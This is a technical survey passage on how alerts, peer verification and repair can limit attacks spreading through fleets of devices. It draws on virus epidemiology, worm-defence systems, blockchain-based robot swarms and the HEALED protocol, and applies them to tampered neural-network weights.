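SCAP shuts out a captured camera but does not make the other cameras harder to attack. In the early 1990s, when computer viruses spread between office PCs on floppy disks, researchers studied what a network gains when neighbours become alert. Kephart and White (1993), in *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence*, proposed that anyone who finds a virus on one machine should also check its neighbours, the machines that exchange disks or programs with it. They called the message that prompts these checks a kill signal.

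### What the virus records showed

Kephart and White, at IBM, recorded virus incidents in a large, stable population of PCs in big companies. An incident begins when a virus enters a company from outside, and its size is the number of PCs infected before someone removes the virus. The companies gave their users anti-virus software, taught them whom to call about a virus, and set up central teams to record and deal with the reports. Kephart and White's *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?* (1992) compares the months when companies were introducing these measures with 1991, when the measures had been in place for some time.

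| | During introduction | 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of an incident | 3.4 PCs | 1.6 PCs |
| Incidents with no more than one infected PC | 63% | 80% |
| Incidents with more than five infected PCs | 12% | 2.5% |
| Share of all infected PCs that belonged to these large incidents | 59% | 19% |

Kephart and White give the new measures most of the credit. But the companies introduced all the measures together, so the figures don't separate the effect of the central teams from that of the software. There was also no comparison group. As a rough substitute, they reinterpreted a survey of other North American organisations and estimated about four infected PCs and disks per incident. The question was ambiguous, so the estimate is weak support for crediting the measures.

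Kephart, White and Chess (1993), in *Computers and epidemiology*, call central reporting and response within an organisation "an extremely effective defense". The central teams did much the same job as a kill signal, because their instructions were to remove the reported infection quickly, along with any others connected with it. The records therefore support checking the neighbours of an infected machine, whether the order comes from a central office or from the machine itself.

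### How a kill signal spreads

The models behind this work compare the rate at which an infected machine passes on the virus with the rate at which users find and remove it. White, Kephart and Chess (1995) explain in *Computer Viruses* that a virus can spread widely only if the first rate is higher than the second. The point at which the two rates are equal is called the epidemic threshold. In one of their simulations with 100 machines, the virus spread five times as fast as users removed it, and the number of infected machines rose and then levelled off. For a network of *N* machines in which any machine can infect any other, Jin gives this level in *Applying Epidemiology in Computer Virus Prevention* as *N*(1 − removal rate / infection rate), or 100 × (1 − 1/5) = 80 machines. When the virus spread 10% more slowly than users removed it, it reached only a few machines and disappeared.

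In this basic model, users discover each infection independently. With a kill signal, one discovery leads to the next. Kephart's *A Biologically Inspired Immune System for Computers* describes the process as follows:

1. A machine detects a virus, removes it and protects itself against a second infection.
2. It sends its neighbours a signal with the information they need to recognise and remove the virus.
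3. A neighbour that finds the virus removes it and sends the signal to its own neighbours.
4. A neighbour without the virus keeps the information, which makes it immune, but doesn't pass the signal on.

Kill signals follow the path of the virus and stop one step beyond it, so one infected PC doesn't set off alerts across the whole company. Kephart reports that the method is especially effective when machines have few contacts or mainly local ones, as robots on a production line might. These results came from theoretical models, and the kill signal was the only part of his proposed system that IBM had not yet built.

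Kill signals can prevent an epidemic even if some neighbours don't respond. *Modeling the Spread and Prevention of Malicious Mobile Code Via Simulation* (Shirey, 2004) reports that Kephart and White first simulated signals that arrive instantly. The probability of an epidemic hardly changed when each neighbour had less than a 25% chance of receiving and obeying the signal, but it fell abruptly to zero above 25%. This threshold probably depends on the simulated network, because a chain of signals can sustain itself only if each cleaned machine leads to at least one more being cleaned on average. That requires a 25% chance if a machine has four infected neighbours, but only 10% if it has ten.

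Kephart and White also simulated slower signals, which have to catch up with the virus. These signals spread like a second, harmless epidemic, and any machine they reach can never catch the virus again.

### The SAIS model

A kill signal for a virus contains a cure, but many warnings only let the recipient be more careful. *Epidemic Spread in Human Networks* (Sahneh and Scoglio, 2011) models this weaker form of protection for human diseases and suggests that the model could also apply to malware. In its SAIS model (susceptible, alert, infected, susceptible), each member of a network is in one of three states. A susceptible device is healthy and unprepared, an alert one is healthy and careful, and an infected one can infect its neighbours.

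| Change of state | Rate |
|---|---|
| Susceptible to infected | *a* for each infected neighbour |
| Susceptible to alert | *k* for each infected neighbour |
| Alert to infected | *b* for each infected neighbour, where *b* is less than *a* |
| Infected to susceptible | *r* |

Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that device *i* is infected and *q*ᵢ the probability that it is alert. It is then susceptible with probability 1 − *p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ. Let *Y*ᵢ be the sum of *p*ⱼ over all neighbours *j* of device *i*, which is the expected number of infected neighbours. The two probabilities change over time *t* as follows:

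d*p*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*(1 − *p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ)*Y*ᵢ + *bq*ᵢ*Y*ᵢ − *rp*ᵢ

d*q*ᵢ/d*t* = *k*(1 − *p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ)*Y*ᵢ − *bq*ᵢ*Y*ᵢ

In the first equation, the three terms stand for infections of susceptible devices, infections of alert devices and recoveries. In the second, susceptible devices become alert, and some alert devices still become infected. The model leaves out the direct return from alert to susceptible because Sahneh and Scoglio assume that it happens much more slowly than the other transitions.

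The equations approximate the real process by using each neighbour's probability of infection instead of its actual state. This requires only two numbers per device, while an exact description of 20 devices would have to track 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations of states. Sahneh and Scoglio note that the approximation tends to overestimate the number of infections.

### Two thresholds

The outcome depends on how densely the devices are connected. Sahneh and Scoglio measure this with the spectral radius ρ, the largest eigenvalue of the table that records which devices are neighbours. If every device has exactly four neighbours, ρ is 4. The ratio *a*/*r* describes the strength of the attack, and the model has two thresholds for it:

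first threshold = 1/ρ

second threshold = 1/ρ + (*k*/*b*)(1/ρ − *b*/*r*)

Below the first threshold, an outbreak shrinks from the start and soon disappears. Between the two thresholds, it grows at first, makes more and more devices alert, and then dies out. Above the second, it never ends, although alertness reduces the number of infected devices.

Alertness doesn't change the first threshold, which doesn't depend on *b* or *k*. Hardly any device is alert at the start of an outbreak, so the attack spreads at its normal rate. The second threshold exists only if *b*/*r* is below 1/ρ, that is, if the attack would die out when every device was alert from the beginning. Otherwise, quicker warnings will reduce the attack's extent but never end it.

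Suppose that each robot in a large fleet has four neighbours and takes an hour on average to recover, so *r* = 1 per hour. An infected robot infects each susceptible neighbour at a rate of *a* = 0.5 per hour and each alert neighbour at *b* = 0.1, and it makes each susceptible neighbour alert at *k* = 0.4. The first threshold is 0.25 and the second is 0.25 + (0.4/0.1) × (0.25 − 0.1) = 0.85. The attack's strength, 0.5, is between them.

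At first, each infected robot infects about 4 × 0.5 = 2 others per hour, twice as many as needed to replace itself. As long as the outbreak continues, the mix of healthy robots moves towards *k* alert ones for every *b* susceptible ones, here four to one. Their average infection rate is then

(*b* × *a* + *k* × *b*)/(*b* + *k*) = *b*(*a* + *k*)/(*b* + *k*) = 0.1 × 0.9/0.5 = 0.18

This is a shorter form of Sahneh and Scoglio's formula for the effective infection rate. An infected robot now infects 4 × 0.18 = 0.72 others per hour, so the outbreak shrinks. The next table shows how the result depends on the alerting rate.

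| Alerting rate *k* per hour | Effective infection rate | Long-run share of infected robots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 17% |
| 0.4 | 0.18 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0% |
| 40 | 0.10 | 0% |

In this fleet, the outbreak ends if the alerting rate *k* is above about 0.17. If neighbours notice only a fraction of the infected robots, *k* falls in proportion. If *k* is 0.4 with full detection, the outbreak still ends as long as neighbours notice at least 42% of infected robots.

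Raising *k* from 4 to 40 barely lowers the effective rate, because that rate can never fall below *b*. A faster warning still keeps the initial outbreak smaller, but a fleet that already delivers alerts quickly would gain more from improving its response to them.

### The simulations

Sahneh and Scoglio first simulated a small network with ρ = 3.14 and set the recovery rate to 1, as in all their examples. With *a* = 2 and both *b* and *k* at 0.1, alertness lowered the number of infected members but didn't end the outbreak. The formula gives an effective rate of 1.05, about half the normal rate but still more than three times the threshold of 0.32. They then raised *k* to 1, which puts the second threshold at about 2.5. At that setting, alertness can eventually stop an attack in this network nearly eight times as strong as the weakest one that can spread.

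The largest simulation had 320 members, with a 20% chance of a connection between any two, and began with 2% of them infected. The normal infection rate was 0.03 and the alerting rate was 0.05. The outbreak continued at a lower level when the infection rate of alert members was 0.02, but died out when it was 0.01. The difference follows from the formulas, which give a first threshold of about 0.0155 for members with about 64 neighbours each. Even if everyone is alert, a rate of 0.02 is above that threshold, while 0.01 is below it.

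Sahneh and Scoglio also simulated the random process on this network, with individual members changing state by chance, and the results agreed reasonably well with the equations. This shows that the simplified equations describe the model well, but all the rates were chosen for illustration, so it doesn't show that the model describes real malware.

### What happens when vigilance fades

Permanent alertness is a convenient assumption for people avoiding a dangerous disease, but a robot can't work slowly or ignore its neighbours forever. If alertness fades, however slowly, the second threshold disappears from the equations. When infections become rare, too few new warnings arrive to replace the alertness that wears off, and the attack can spread again. In the fleet with *k* = 0.4, if alertness lasted 100 hours on average, about 1.7% of the robots would remain infected instead of none. In a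 fleet of 50, that is less than one robot, so the outbreak would probably end by chance.

Other models show the limits of temporary caution. Shirey describes work by Wang and Wang in which users are more careful for a while after a virus infects their own machine. This slowed the virus but didn't change the epidemic threshold. In *Selfish Response to Epidemic Propagation*, by Theodorakopoulos, Le Boudec and Baras, users decide whether to protect themselves based on the level of infection they hear about. The faster users learned the current level, the more infections there were in the long run, probably because well-informed users also drop their protection sooner when the danger seems to have passed. A device should therefore not stop being vigilant just because it has stopped receiving alerts.

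A real episode in 1992 followed a similar course. The Michelangelo virus overwrote parts of a PC's hard disk on 6 March, and news reports predicted that it would damage as many as millions of machines. White and colleagues describe how people queued to buy anti-virus software. In the two weeks before the date, virus reports rose to unprecedented levels because so many people were checking. People found another virus, Stoned, about three times as often as Michelangelo. Reports then stayed below their earlier level for a few months before rising again.

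The widespread checking removed hidden infections, including many unrelated to the warning. But the effect was temporary, and White and colleagues considered the money and time spent out of proportion to the danger. They estimated that ordinary faults would cause about as many hard disk failures on 6 March as Michelangelo would.

### Attacks that spread and attacks that don't

The SAIS model applies to a hardware attack only if each altered device can alter others. A malicious program might meet this condition by using Rowhammer to change one robot's weights and then copying itself to the next robot. The model does not apply when a person attacks with an electromagnetic probe, because a robot whose weights are damaged this way cannot damage the weights of the robot beside it.

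| Attack | Where it goes next | Does each altered device attack others? |
|---|---|---|
| Program that changes weights and copies itself | Connected devices | Yes |
| Program that changes weights and moves on | One connected device at a time | No, there is only one attacking program |
| One sender that attacks every robot over the network | All reachable devices at once | No |
| Person with a probe | Any device within reach | No |

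If every copy of a self-copying program takes over one more device each hour, one infected device becomes 1,024 after ten hours. A program that changes one device per hour and then moves on will have changed only 11 in that time, including the first. This second kind of program may use the same links as the alerts, but there is no epidemic to stop, because the number of attackers doesn't grow with the number of altered devices.

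A simple calculation shows how this changes the value of alertness. Suppose a person attempts *m* attacks per hour, each succeeds with probability *s*, and the owner repairs altered devices at a rate *r*. The average number of altered devices settles at

*ms*/*r*

With two attempts per hour, a success rate of 50% and repairs that take an hour, on average one device is altered at any given time. If 80% of the fleet is alert and alertness cuts the success rate to 10%, the average success rate falls to 18% and the average number of altered devices to 0.36. In the fleet of robots, the same reduction, from 0.5 to 0.18, ended the outbreak. Here it prevents 64% of the successful attacks, and the rest continue until the attacker stops or is caught. The timing of an alert relative to the attacker's next visit also matters, but this formula uses averages and doesn't account for it.

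Both calculations assume that an alert device is harder to attack. This is plausible for attacks over a network, since a warned robot can refuse messages from the infected part or suspend programs it doesn't trust. It is much less plausible for a pulse that passes through the casing and disturbs the memory whether or not the robot expects it. If alertness makes no difference to the attack, *b* equals *a*. The effective infection rate is then *a* for any value of *k*, so the SAIS model gives no reason to send alerts.

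More frequent checks can still help, because they shorten the time until someone repairs the device. In the formula *ms*/*r*, making repairs twice as fast halves the number of altered devices, even if attacks succeed as often as before. Sahneh and Scoglio's model leaves out this benefit because it gives all infected devices the same recovery rate. The kill signal relies on this benefit, since its first effect is to find existing infections sooner. For physical attacks, Kephart and White's advice to check the neighbours is therefore more useful than the SAIS thresholds.

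Hardware attacks also require a different definition of neighbour. PCs that exchanged disks were likely to share a virus, but an attacker on foot will probably go to the next robot in the hall, even if the two robots never communicate. An attacker who exploits a flaw in one type of memory chip will look for other devices with that chip. The first alerts should therefore go to the devices the attacker is most likely to try next, which may be far away in the communication network.

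The alert can also take a different route from the attack. Chen and Carley (2004), in *The Impact of Countermeasure Propagation on the Prevalence of Computer Viruses*, point out that an infected machine often cannot warn others. They simulated warnings and software repairs that travel over a separate network and also reach uninfected machines, which can pass them on. With data from real viruses, this worked better than the kill signal, which they modelled as reaching only infected machines. In Kephart's description, healthy neighbours receive the kill signal too. The advantage was large when the warnings spread faster than the virus or travelled over a better-connected network than the virus did. The robots' shared ledger similarly reaches every subscriber, including those with no link to the attacked robot.

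Chen and Carley assume that every warning is genuine and harmless. In the SAIS model, alertness has no drawbacks. Kephart leaves open how to stop false kill signals, which he expects from faulty detectors, software bugs and malicious users.

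## Which alerts to believe: worm alarms and robot swarms with lying members

Detectors make mistakes, and in a large fleet even very rare ones add up. Suppose a thousand devices each check their model once a second, and one check in a million raises a false alarm. The fleet runs 86.4 million checks a day, which produce about 86 false alarms. If each alarm puts every device on guard for ten minutes, an average of 0.6 alarms fall into any ten-minute period. When alarms arrive at random, the chance that at least one arrived in the past ten minutes is

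1 − e^(−0.6) ≈ 0.45

The fleet therefore spends about 45% of its time on guard even when no one is attacking. If a real attack happens once a month, only about one alert in 2,600 is real.

A better detector would help, but it would have to be very good. To keep the fleet on guard for no more than 1% of the time, the detector could raise only one false alarm in about 60 million checks. With the 4.2% false alarm rate that Rahaman and colleagues measured for their activation monitor, the same fleet would produce 42 false alarms every second. Changing the rule for reacting is often easier:

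| Rule | False alerts a device reacts to per day | Time on guard |
|---|---|---|
| React to every alarm in the fleet | 86 | 45% |
| React only to alarms from the ten nearest devices | 0.9 | 0.6% |
| React when two devices raise an alarm within one minute | 5 | about 3% |

The last row assumes that false alarms are independent. If the first snow of winter confuses an activation monitor, many cameras will raise an alarm in the same minute, and waiting for a second report will not filter out these false alarms.

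An attacker who controls a device and its keys can also hold back true alerts or send false ones on purpose, like the forged maps in PADS.

### Counting the neighbours that raise the alarm

A simple defence is to wait until several devices report the same thing. *Phagocytes* (Chen, Lua and colleagues, 2011) uses this rule to protect file-sharing networks against worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer without human help. The system elects a small share of the computers as guards, called Phagocytes, and each guard watches a group of ordinary computers. In the prototype, a guard compares the last 100 requests of each computer in its group. If more than half of the computers behave alike, it concludes that a worm is at work.

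A guard that detects a worm alerts all its neighbouring guards at once. A guard that has only received alerts passes them on only after more than a set share of its neighbours (half in the prototype) have sent one. Chen and colleagues intend the threshold to limit how far an alert travels and to resist malicious alerts from infected guards.

A guard with ten neighbours needs six alerts before it passes one on, so five liars cannot make it spread a false alert. Suppose a fleet of robots uses the same rule, and an attacker changes the weights of robot A. Only A's own check reveals the change. A warns its ten neighbours, but each has received only one of the six alerts it needs, so none passes the warning on. The warning may still be useful if the attacker walks to the next robot in the hall, but it never reaches a robot at the other end of the factory that has the same vulnerable memory chip.

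Silence works against the threshold too. If an attacker has captured five of the ten neighbours and keeps them quiet, the other five cannot reach six alerts even if they all notice the attack. For a threshold of *m* alerts to work, with *f* lying neighbours and *h* honest neighbours that report the attack, it has to satisfy

*f* < *m* ≤ *h*

Honest witnesses must outnumber liars. The next table shows the trade-off for a device with five neighbours. The second column assumes that there is no attack and that each neighbour has a 10% chance of lying. The third assumes a real attack that each neighbour has a 60% chance of noticing, and the last assumes a real attack that only one neighbour can notice.

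| Alerts needed | False alert gets through | True alert gets through | True alert with one witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 99% | Always |
| 2 | 8% | 91% | Never |
| 3 | 0.9% | 68% | Never |
| 4 | 0.05% | 34% | Never |

Requiring a minimum number of alerts works for worms because a spreading worm keeps reaching new devices that can report it. A localised hardware attack may be detected by only one device, in which case any threshold above one alert would block the warning.

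The second column is also too optimistic, because an attacker who captures devices in one place will control several neighbours of the same victim. *Swarm Oracle* (2025), which presents a protocol for robots to agree on data, warns that some approaches may fail when a sparsely connected swarm's network splits, especially if malicious robots target particular neighbourhoods.

Chen and colleagues simulated their system on real file-sharing networks of up to 1.2 million computers. The system contained worms well if they started on fewer than 1% of the vulnerable machines. Making half of the guards immune at the start worked about as well as making all of them immune. But the infected guards in these simulations spread the worm without sending false alerts. The design also assumes that a worm cannot disable a guard's detection or alert modules. The results therefore support the claim that the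 system responds quickly, but the simulations did not test whether its threshold protects against lying guards.

### Alerts that the recipient can test

Waiting for more reports gives a worm time to spread. Shakkottai and Srikant calculate in *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms* that a worm about as fast as Slammer would infect much of a population of 85,000 computers in about eight minutes. The number of machines infected by Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds, so a 30-second delay would have meant about eleven times as many infected machines.

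A recipient doesn't need to wait for a second report if it can test the first one. Costa, Crowcroft and colleagues (2005), in *Vigilante*, built a worm defence on this idea. Their self-certifying alert contains the messages that a worm uses to take over a program, so any computer with the same program can try them out:

1. A detector notices that incoming messages are about to take control of a program. It writes an alert that names the program, includes the messages and gives the position where the worm inserts the address of the code it wants to run.
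2. The recipient has a copy of the program ready in a sandbox, a sealed environment where the test can do no damage.
3. It replaces the worm's address with the address of a harmless function called Verified, and sends the messages to the copy.
4. If Verified runs, the messages can take over the program. If nothing happens before a time limit, the recipient discards the alert.

The alert for the Slammer worm was 457 bytes long and took 10 milliseconds to test. Alerts for two other worms, Blaster and CodeRed, took 18 and 75 milliseconds. Keeping the sandbox ready used less than 1% of the processor's time and about 84 megabytes of memory.

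A successful test proves that the recipient's program is vulnerable, regardless of who sent the alert or why. A malicious sender could report a real weakness that no worm is using yet, but the recipient would still benefit from fixing it. The detector runs the same test before sending an alert, which removes its own false alarms. The test can miss real attacks, for example if the program converts the inserted address before using it, or if the attack works only when parts of the program run in a particular order.

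Attackers could still waste recipients' time with fake alerts, so computers in Vigilante forward only alerts they have verified, ignore repeats and limit how many alerts they test from each neighbour. To join the network, a computer needs a certificate from an offline authority, which assigns it a random identity. This stops an attacker from inventing extra members or choosing its neighbours.

To stop captured computers from suppressing an alert, each computer sends it to all its neighbours, so it travels by many routes. Suppose a tenth of the computers drop every alert and each route passes through four computers. A single route then fails about 34% of the time, but three separate routes all fail only about 4% of the time. If computers forward only alerts they have verified, fewer can forward each one, because a computer without the vulnerable program can't run the test. Costa and colleagues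 prefer to leave most of the forwarding to well-connected computers that keep sandboxed copies of many programs.

The Vigilante paper simulated 500,000 computers, 75,000 of them vulnerable to the Slammer worm. With detectors on just 75 of the vulnerable computers (0.1%), the worm infected less than 5% of the vulnerable computers, even when every infected computer continuously sent fake alerts and there was no limit on the number of alerts tested. Once the worm reached a detector, the alert took about 2.5 seconds to reach almost all vulnerable computers. Vigilante was less effective when each test took a full second, so it may also be less effective on small devices that would need that long to test an alert about a neural network.

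### What would prove that a model has changed?

An alert about a changed model could carry several kinds of evidence, but none of them proves as much as Vigilante's alerts do.

| Evidence in the alert | The recipient's test | What it shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages that changed the weights | Send them to a sandboxed copy | The same attack works on the recipient | Nothing about physical attacks |
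| List of flipped bits | Flip them in a copy of the model | These flips would do harm | Whether anyone flipped them |
| Signed digest | Check the signature and compare the digest | The protected hardware reported a mismatch | Whether that hardware is sound |
| Signed input and answer | Run the input on a sound model | The device gave a wrong answer | The cause |

Replaying messages comes closest to Vigilante. It could work in the HistoTrust scenario, where an attacker changes a robot's weights by sending very small messages. But a robot cannot replay an electromagnetic pulse in a sandbox. Rowhammer is also difficult to replay because it depends on weak cells in a particular memory chip, so a test might not reproduce the attack on a device that is vulnerable elsewhere in its memory.

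A list of 13 flipped bits would fit in less than 100 bytes, and a recipient could quickly confirm that these flips ruin its model. This would be weak evidence of an attack, though, because anyone with a copy of the model can search for 13 harmful flips and report them as an attack. Vigilante's test is informative because most messages cannot take over a program, whereas probably every unprotected network has some set of flips that would ruin it.

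A signed digest shows what the protected hardware reported, but it doesn't show that the hardware is sound. An attacker who has extracted the key can sign a correct digest for a damaged model or a wrong digest for a healthy one. As with signed entries in a PADS map, a captured device can use its own key only to sign reports about itself, but these reports still disrupt the fleet if each one puts all devices on alert.

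Signed answers would let neighbours report a device that doesn't report itself. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system that keeps a secure record of the messages each computer sends and receives. If a correct computer observes the effects of a fault, the system eventually links the fault to the computer responsible, and a correct computer can always defend itself against a false accusation.

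A neural network suits this approach because another device can repeat its calculation. Suppose a camera signs an image together with its answer, "12 people". A neighbour runs the same image through an intact copy of the model and gets 37. The neighbour can then send the signed image and answer to any other device with that model, which can repeat the test. The neighbour cannot forge the camera's signature, and it cannot pair the answer with a different image because the signature covers both.

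This evidence has practical limits. Devices with different chips may round decimal numbers differently, so the comparison works best with integer arithmetic or an allowance for small differences. An uncompressed colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is about 150 kilobytes and takes nearly five seconds to send at 250 kilobits per second. The test cannot distinguish an attack from a worn memory cell. It proves only that the camera signed a wrong answer, but that is enough reason to stop using its counts.

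### Robots that agree on a number while some of them lie

Even if no device can prove its report, a fleet can use a common rule to combine reports. *Blockchain Technology Secures Robot Swarms* (Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo, 2020) tested such a rule with 20 simulated robots on a floor of 400 black and white tiles. The robots moved at random and had to estimate the share of white tiles, which was 75% in the tests with liars. Up to seven robots lied by always reporting 0%. Each robot could communicate only within 50 centimetres and was connected to 2.4 others on average.

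The study compared three ways to combine the reports. In the first, each robot repeatedly averages its own measurement with its neighbours' estimates. In the second, called W-MSR, each robot discards up to two of the highest and two of the lowest values before averaging. In the third, the robots send their measurements to a smart contract on a shared ledger.

Sending a measurement to the contract requires a deposit of 40 ether, the ledger's digital currency. The contract collects 20 measurements per round and accepts those less than 20 percentage points from the current estimate. It divides all the deposits among the robots whose measurements it accepted. If it accepts 15 of the 20, each of these robots receives

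20 × 40 / 15 = 53.3 ether

An accepted robot gains 13.3 ether, while a rejected one loses 40. The robots start with nothing and earn 5 ether for each block they add to the ledger, so a robot without other income needs about 160 seconds to afford one measurement.

| | Averaging | W-MSR | Smart contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liars | Works well | Works well | Works well, with slightly more variation |
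| One liar | Typical extra error of more than 10 points | Copes | Copes |
| More than three liars | Fails | Error rises quickly | Little change after 1,000 seconds |
| One liar with many false identities | Fails | Fails | Copes |

The last row describes a Sybil attack, in which one robot pretends to be many. The lying robot created a new identity every second, which defeated both averaging and W-MSR. New identities don't help against the contract because they come without ether, and dividing its existing ether among them doesn't let the attacker pay for more measurements.

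Part of the contract's advantage comes from how Strobel and colleagues measured the error. They picked one robot at random at the end of each run and compared its estimate with the true value. With seven liars, they had a 35% chance of picking a liar, whose estimate was off by 75 points under either of the older methods. Under the contract, even a liar's copy of the ledger contained the shared estimate. The 10-point figure in the table comes from a second measure, which avoids this problem by covering only the honest robots.

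The contract did less well when the robots had to decide for themselves when to stop. They stopped once the estimate changed by less than two points between rounds, and with seven liars the average error was about 20 points. The first round may be responsible, because the contract has no estimate yet and accepts everything. If each robot sends one measurement, the first estimate is about

(13 × 75% + 7 × 0%) / 20 ≈ 49%

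The contract then accepts only values between 29% and 69%. This excludes the liars' values but also a typical honest measurement of 75%, so only unusually low honest measurements can raise the estimate.

The ledger takes up storage and adds delay. It grew to 6.8 megabytes after 1,000 seconds and 33 megabytes after 24 hours. At 33 megabytes a day, a 16-gigabyte card would fill up in about 485 days. For 1,000 robots, Strobel and colleagues estimate an upper limit of 1.5 gigabytes a day. They advise against using the ledger for messages that need a fast reaction, because every measurement has to wait for a block. The ledger also relies on proof of work, which an intruder with enough computing power could overpower in such a small network.

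In *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023) repeated the task with up to 24 physical robots and replaced proof of work with proof of authority. With nine liars among 24 robots and 25% white tiles, the median error stayed below 2.2 points, while simple averaging would have been off by about 9 points. The robots took longer to agree as the number of liars grew. In a ten-hour simulation with 120 robots, the ledger reached 73.6 megabytes, and each robot used about 2 kilobytes per second of radio bandwidth. The researchers acknowledge that smarter liars could get around the contract.

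### Liars who stay within the limit

Since the contract's rules are public, a liar can calculate which false values it will accept. Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, simulated robots that always report about 9 points less than the current estimate, when the contract accepts deviations of up to 10. If a share *f* of the reports comes from such liars and the contract accepts all the honest ones, the estimate settles below the true value by

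9 × *f* / (1 − *f*) points

If a third of the reports are false, the estimate falls by 4.5 points, and if half are, it falls by 9. Above about 53%, the estimate is more than 10 points from the honest reports, so the contract starts to reject them and the estimate can fall to zero. Random variation in honest measurements can cause this at a lower share of false reports. Zakir and colleagues also found that the contract failed when half of the original swarm always reported 0%, even if all later arrivals were honest.

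They propose letting the robots vote instead. Each robot uses its own method to list suspects, so liars can't read the limit in a public contract. If a robot appears on at least half of the lists, the contract removes it. New robots must contribute a set number of valid measurements before they can vote.

In one test, two more liars joined a swarm with 12 honest robots after every removal. When newcomers had to contribute ten measurements before voting, liars made up as much as 80% of the swarm at one point, but less than a third at the end, after new arrivals had stopped. When one measurement was enough, their share reached 100% in the simulations, because they gained votes early and removed the honest robots. The longer probation also reduced wrongful removals but didn't eliminate them.

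### When the honest report is the outlier

All the robots in these experiments measure the same floor, so honest reports tend to agree. The 2020 experiments by Strobel and colleagues also included a floor with all the black tiles on one side. Honest robots on that side measured 0%, just like the liars. When there were no liars, the simple average was more accurate than either protected method.

When an attack affects only a few devices, a rule that rejects outliers can discard a true alert. If 19 robots report that their models are intact and one reports a mismatch, the rule will discard the only important message. The 19 reports don't contradict it, because they describe different devices. Outlier rules are more useful when several devices observe the same thing, such as cameras counting people in one hall.

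The deposit is easier to adapt to alerts. A device could pay a deposit with each alert and get it back when an inspection confirms the mismatch, so a captured device that sends false alerts would soon run out of money. The owner would have to give each device enough to cover honest mistakes and still afford an alert when a real attack follows. In the fleet of a thousand devices, an average device raises a false alarm about once every twelve days.

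## What a warned device does: healing, exclusion and reduced operation

An alert protects a device only if the device then changes something that affects the attack. The table lists six responses, roughly from least to most burdensome.

| Response | What it achieves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Check more often | Finds altered weights sooner | Processor time and energy |
| Reload the model from a protected copy | Removes changes in working memory | A short pause, and storage the attacker can't reach |
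| Require a second device's agreement | Catches wrong answers, including those from brief faults | Delay, and a second device that can do the same task |
| Ignore the suspect | Keeps out its false data and messages | The suspect's work, if it is healthy |
| Hand control to a person | Adds judgement and outside information | Minutes of waiting and someone's attention |
| Stop | Prevents harmful actions | All output, and safety where the device has to keep running |

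More frequent checks can take very little processor time. Suppose a robot needs 10 milliseconds to hash its model and normally does so once an hour. An altered weight then goes unnoticed for half an hour on average. Checking every ten seconds reduces this to five seconds and takes 3.6 seconds of processor time per hour.

Whether a response is worthwhile depends on the probability *p* that the alert is real, the loss *L* that an attack would cause, the share *e* of that loss the response would prevent, and the cost *C* of responding. The device should respond if

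*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*

In the fleet of a thousand devices with 86 false alarms a day, only about one alert in 2,600 was real. If an attack would cost €100,000 and the response would prevent all of it, responding to one alert is worth about €38. That justifies an extra check, but not a production stop that costs €500. The check also provides new evidence, because *p* rises if the check fails. A device should therefore usually start with the cheap responses.

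### HEALED: clean memory from a neighbour

Most attestation protocols detect altered devices but do not repair them. HEALED, which Ibrahim and colleagues published in 2019, lets devices repair one another. Each device divides its protected memory into equal segments and computes a digest of each. It then builds a Merkle hash tree by hashing these digests in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single digest, the root, remains. A changed bit alters the digest of its segment and every digest on the path from there to the root.

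The protocol works as follows:

1. At regular intervals, each device picks another at random and sends it a fresh random number. The chosen device computes its root and returns an authentication code for the root and the number, using a key the two devices share.
2. The first device knows what the root should be. If the code is wrong, it looks for a healer, which is a device with the same approved software. It can do the job itself if its own software matches. Otherwise it broadcasts a request, which other devices pass on for a limited number of hops.
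3. A suitable healer replies with authenticated proof that its own memory is intact.
4. The healer compares its tree with the damaged device's tree, starting at the root. It follows only the branches that differ until it reaches the altered segments.
5. The healer sends the correct contents of those segments with an authentication code. The damaged device checks the code and overwrites the altered memory.

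Ibrahim and colleagues tested this with 100 kilobytes of code in 128 segments of about 800 bytes, which gives a tree with seven levels below the root. If one segment is wrong, the healer needs seven pairs of 20-byte digests (280 bytes in total) to find it, and then sends only that segment, about 800 bytes, instead of the whole program.

The test used six drones with Raspberry Pi computers, four running the protocol and two relaying messages. Averaged over 100 runs, one drone took 11 milliseconds to check two others, and healing a drone through one relay took 34 milliseconds. In simulations of much weaker hardware, checking and then healing four devices took as little as 0.6 seconds and used an estimated 21 millijoules.

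A device will usually wait much longer for a check than the repair takes. In a fleet of 40 devices that each pick one other at random to check, a device has a 36% chance of going unchecked in a given round. A peer alert could shorten the wait by having devices check the attacker's likely next targets first.

HEALED also requires every device to share a separate key with each device it may check or heal. In a group of 40 devices, each stores at most 39 keys, or 780 bytes. In a group of 8,196, each would store up to 164 kilobytes. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that this arrangement suits only small groups under one owner.

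### Could HEALED repair a neural network?

HEALED protects static memory, which can include weights in flash. A one-megabyte neural network would fit into 1,024 segments of one kilobyte. If an attacker flips 13 bits in 13 different segments, the devices exchange at most about 18 kilobytes, including the digests. At 250 kilobits per second, this takes 0.6 seconds, while sending the whole model would take 34 seconds.

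The advantage disappears after a broad electromagnetic pulse. In experiments by Breier and colleagues, a pulse corrupted at least 6% of the bits in the memory it hit. With damage that dense, virtually every segment in the affected area would contain errors, so the healer would have to send all those segments.

HEALED's threat model covers malicious software and attackers on the network, but not physical attacks. The next table applies the protocol to the hardware attacks discussed earlier.

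| Damage | Could HEALED repair it? |
|---|---|
| Altered weights in flash | Yes, if the keys are safe and a healthy device has the same model |
| Altered weights in working memory only | No, but reloading the intact flash copy would |
| Fault during one calculation | No, because the memory contains no error to find |
| Defective memory cell | Perhaps briefly, until the bit goes wrong again |
| Extracted keys | No |
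| Malicious circuit in the chip | No |

Extracted keys are especially dangerous during healing, because an attacker who has them can present a damaged device as a healer and send altered weights with a valid authentication code. A safer design would therefore have the recipient recompute the root after receiving the weights and compare it with the manufacturer's reference.

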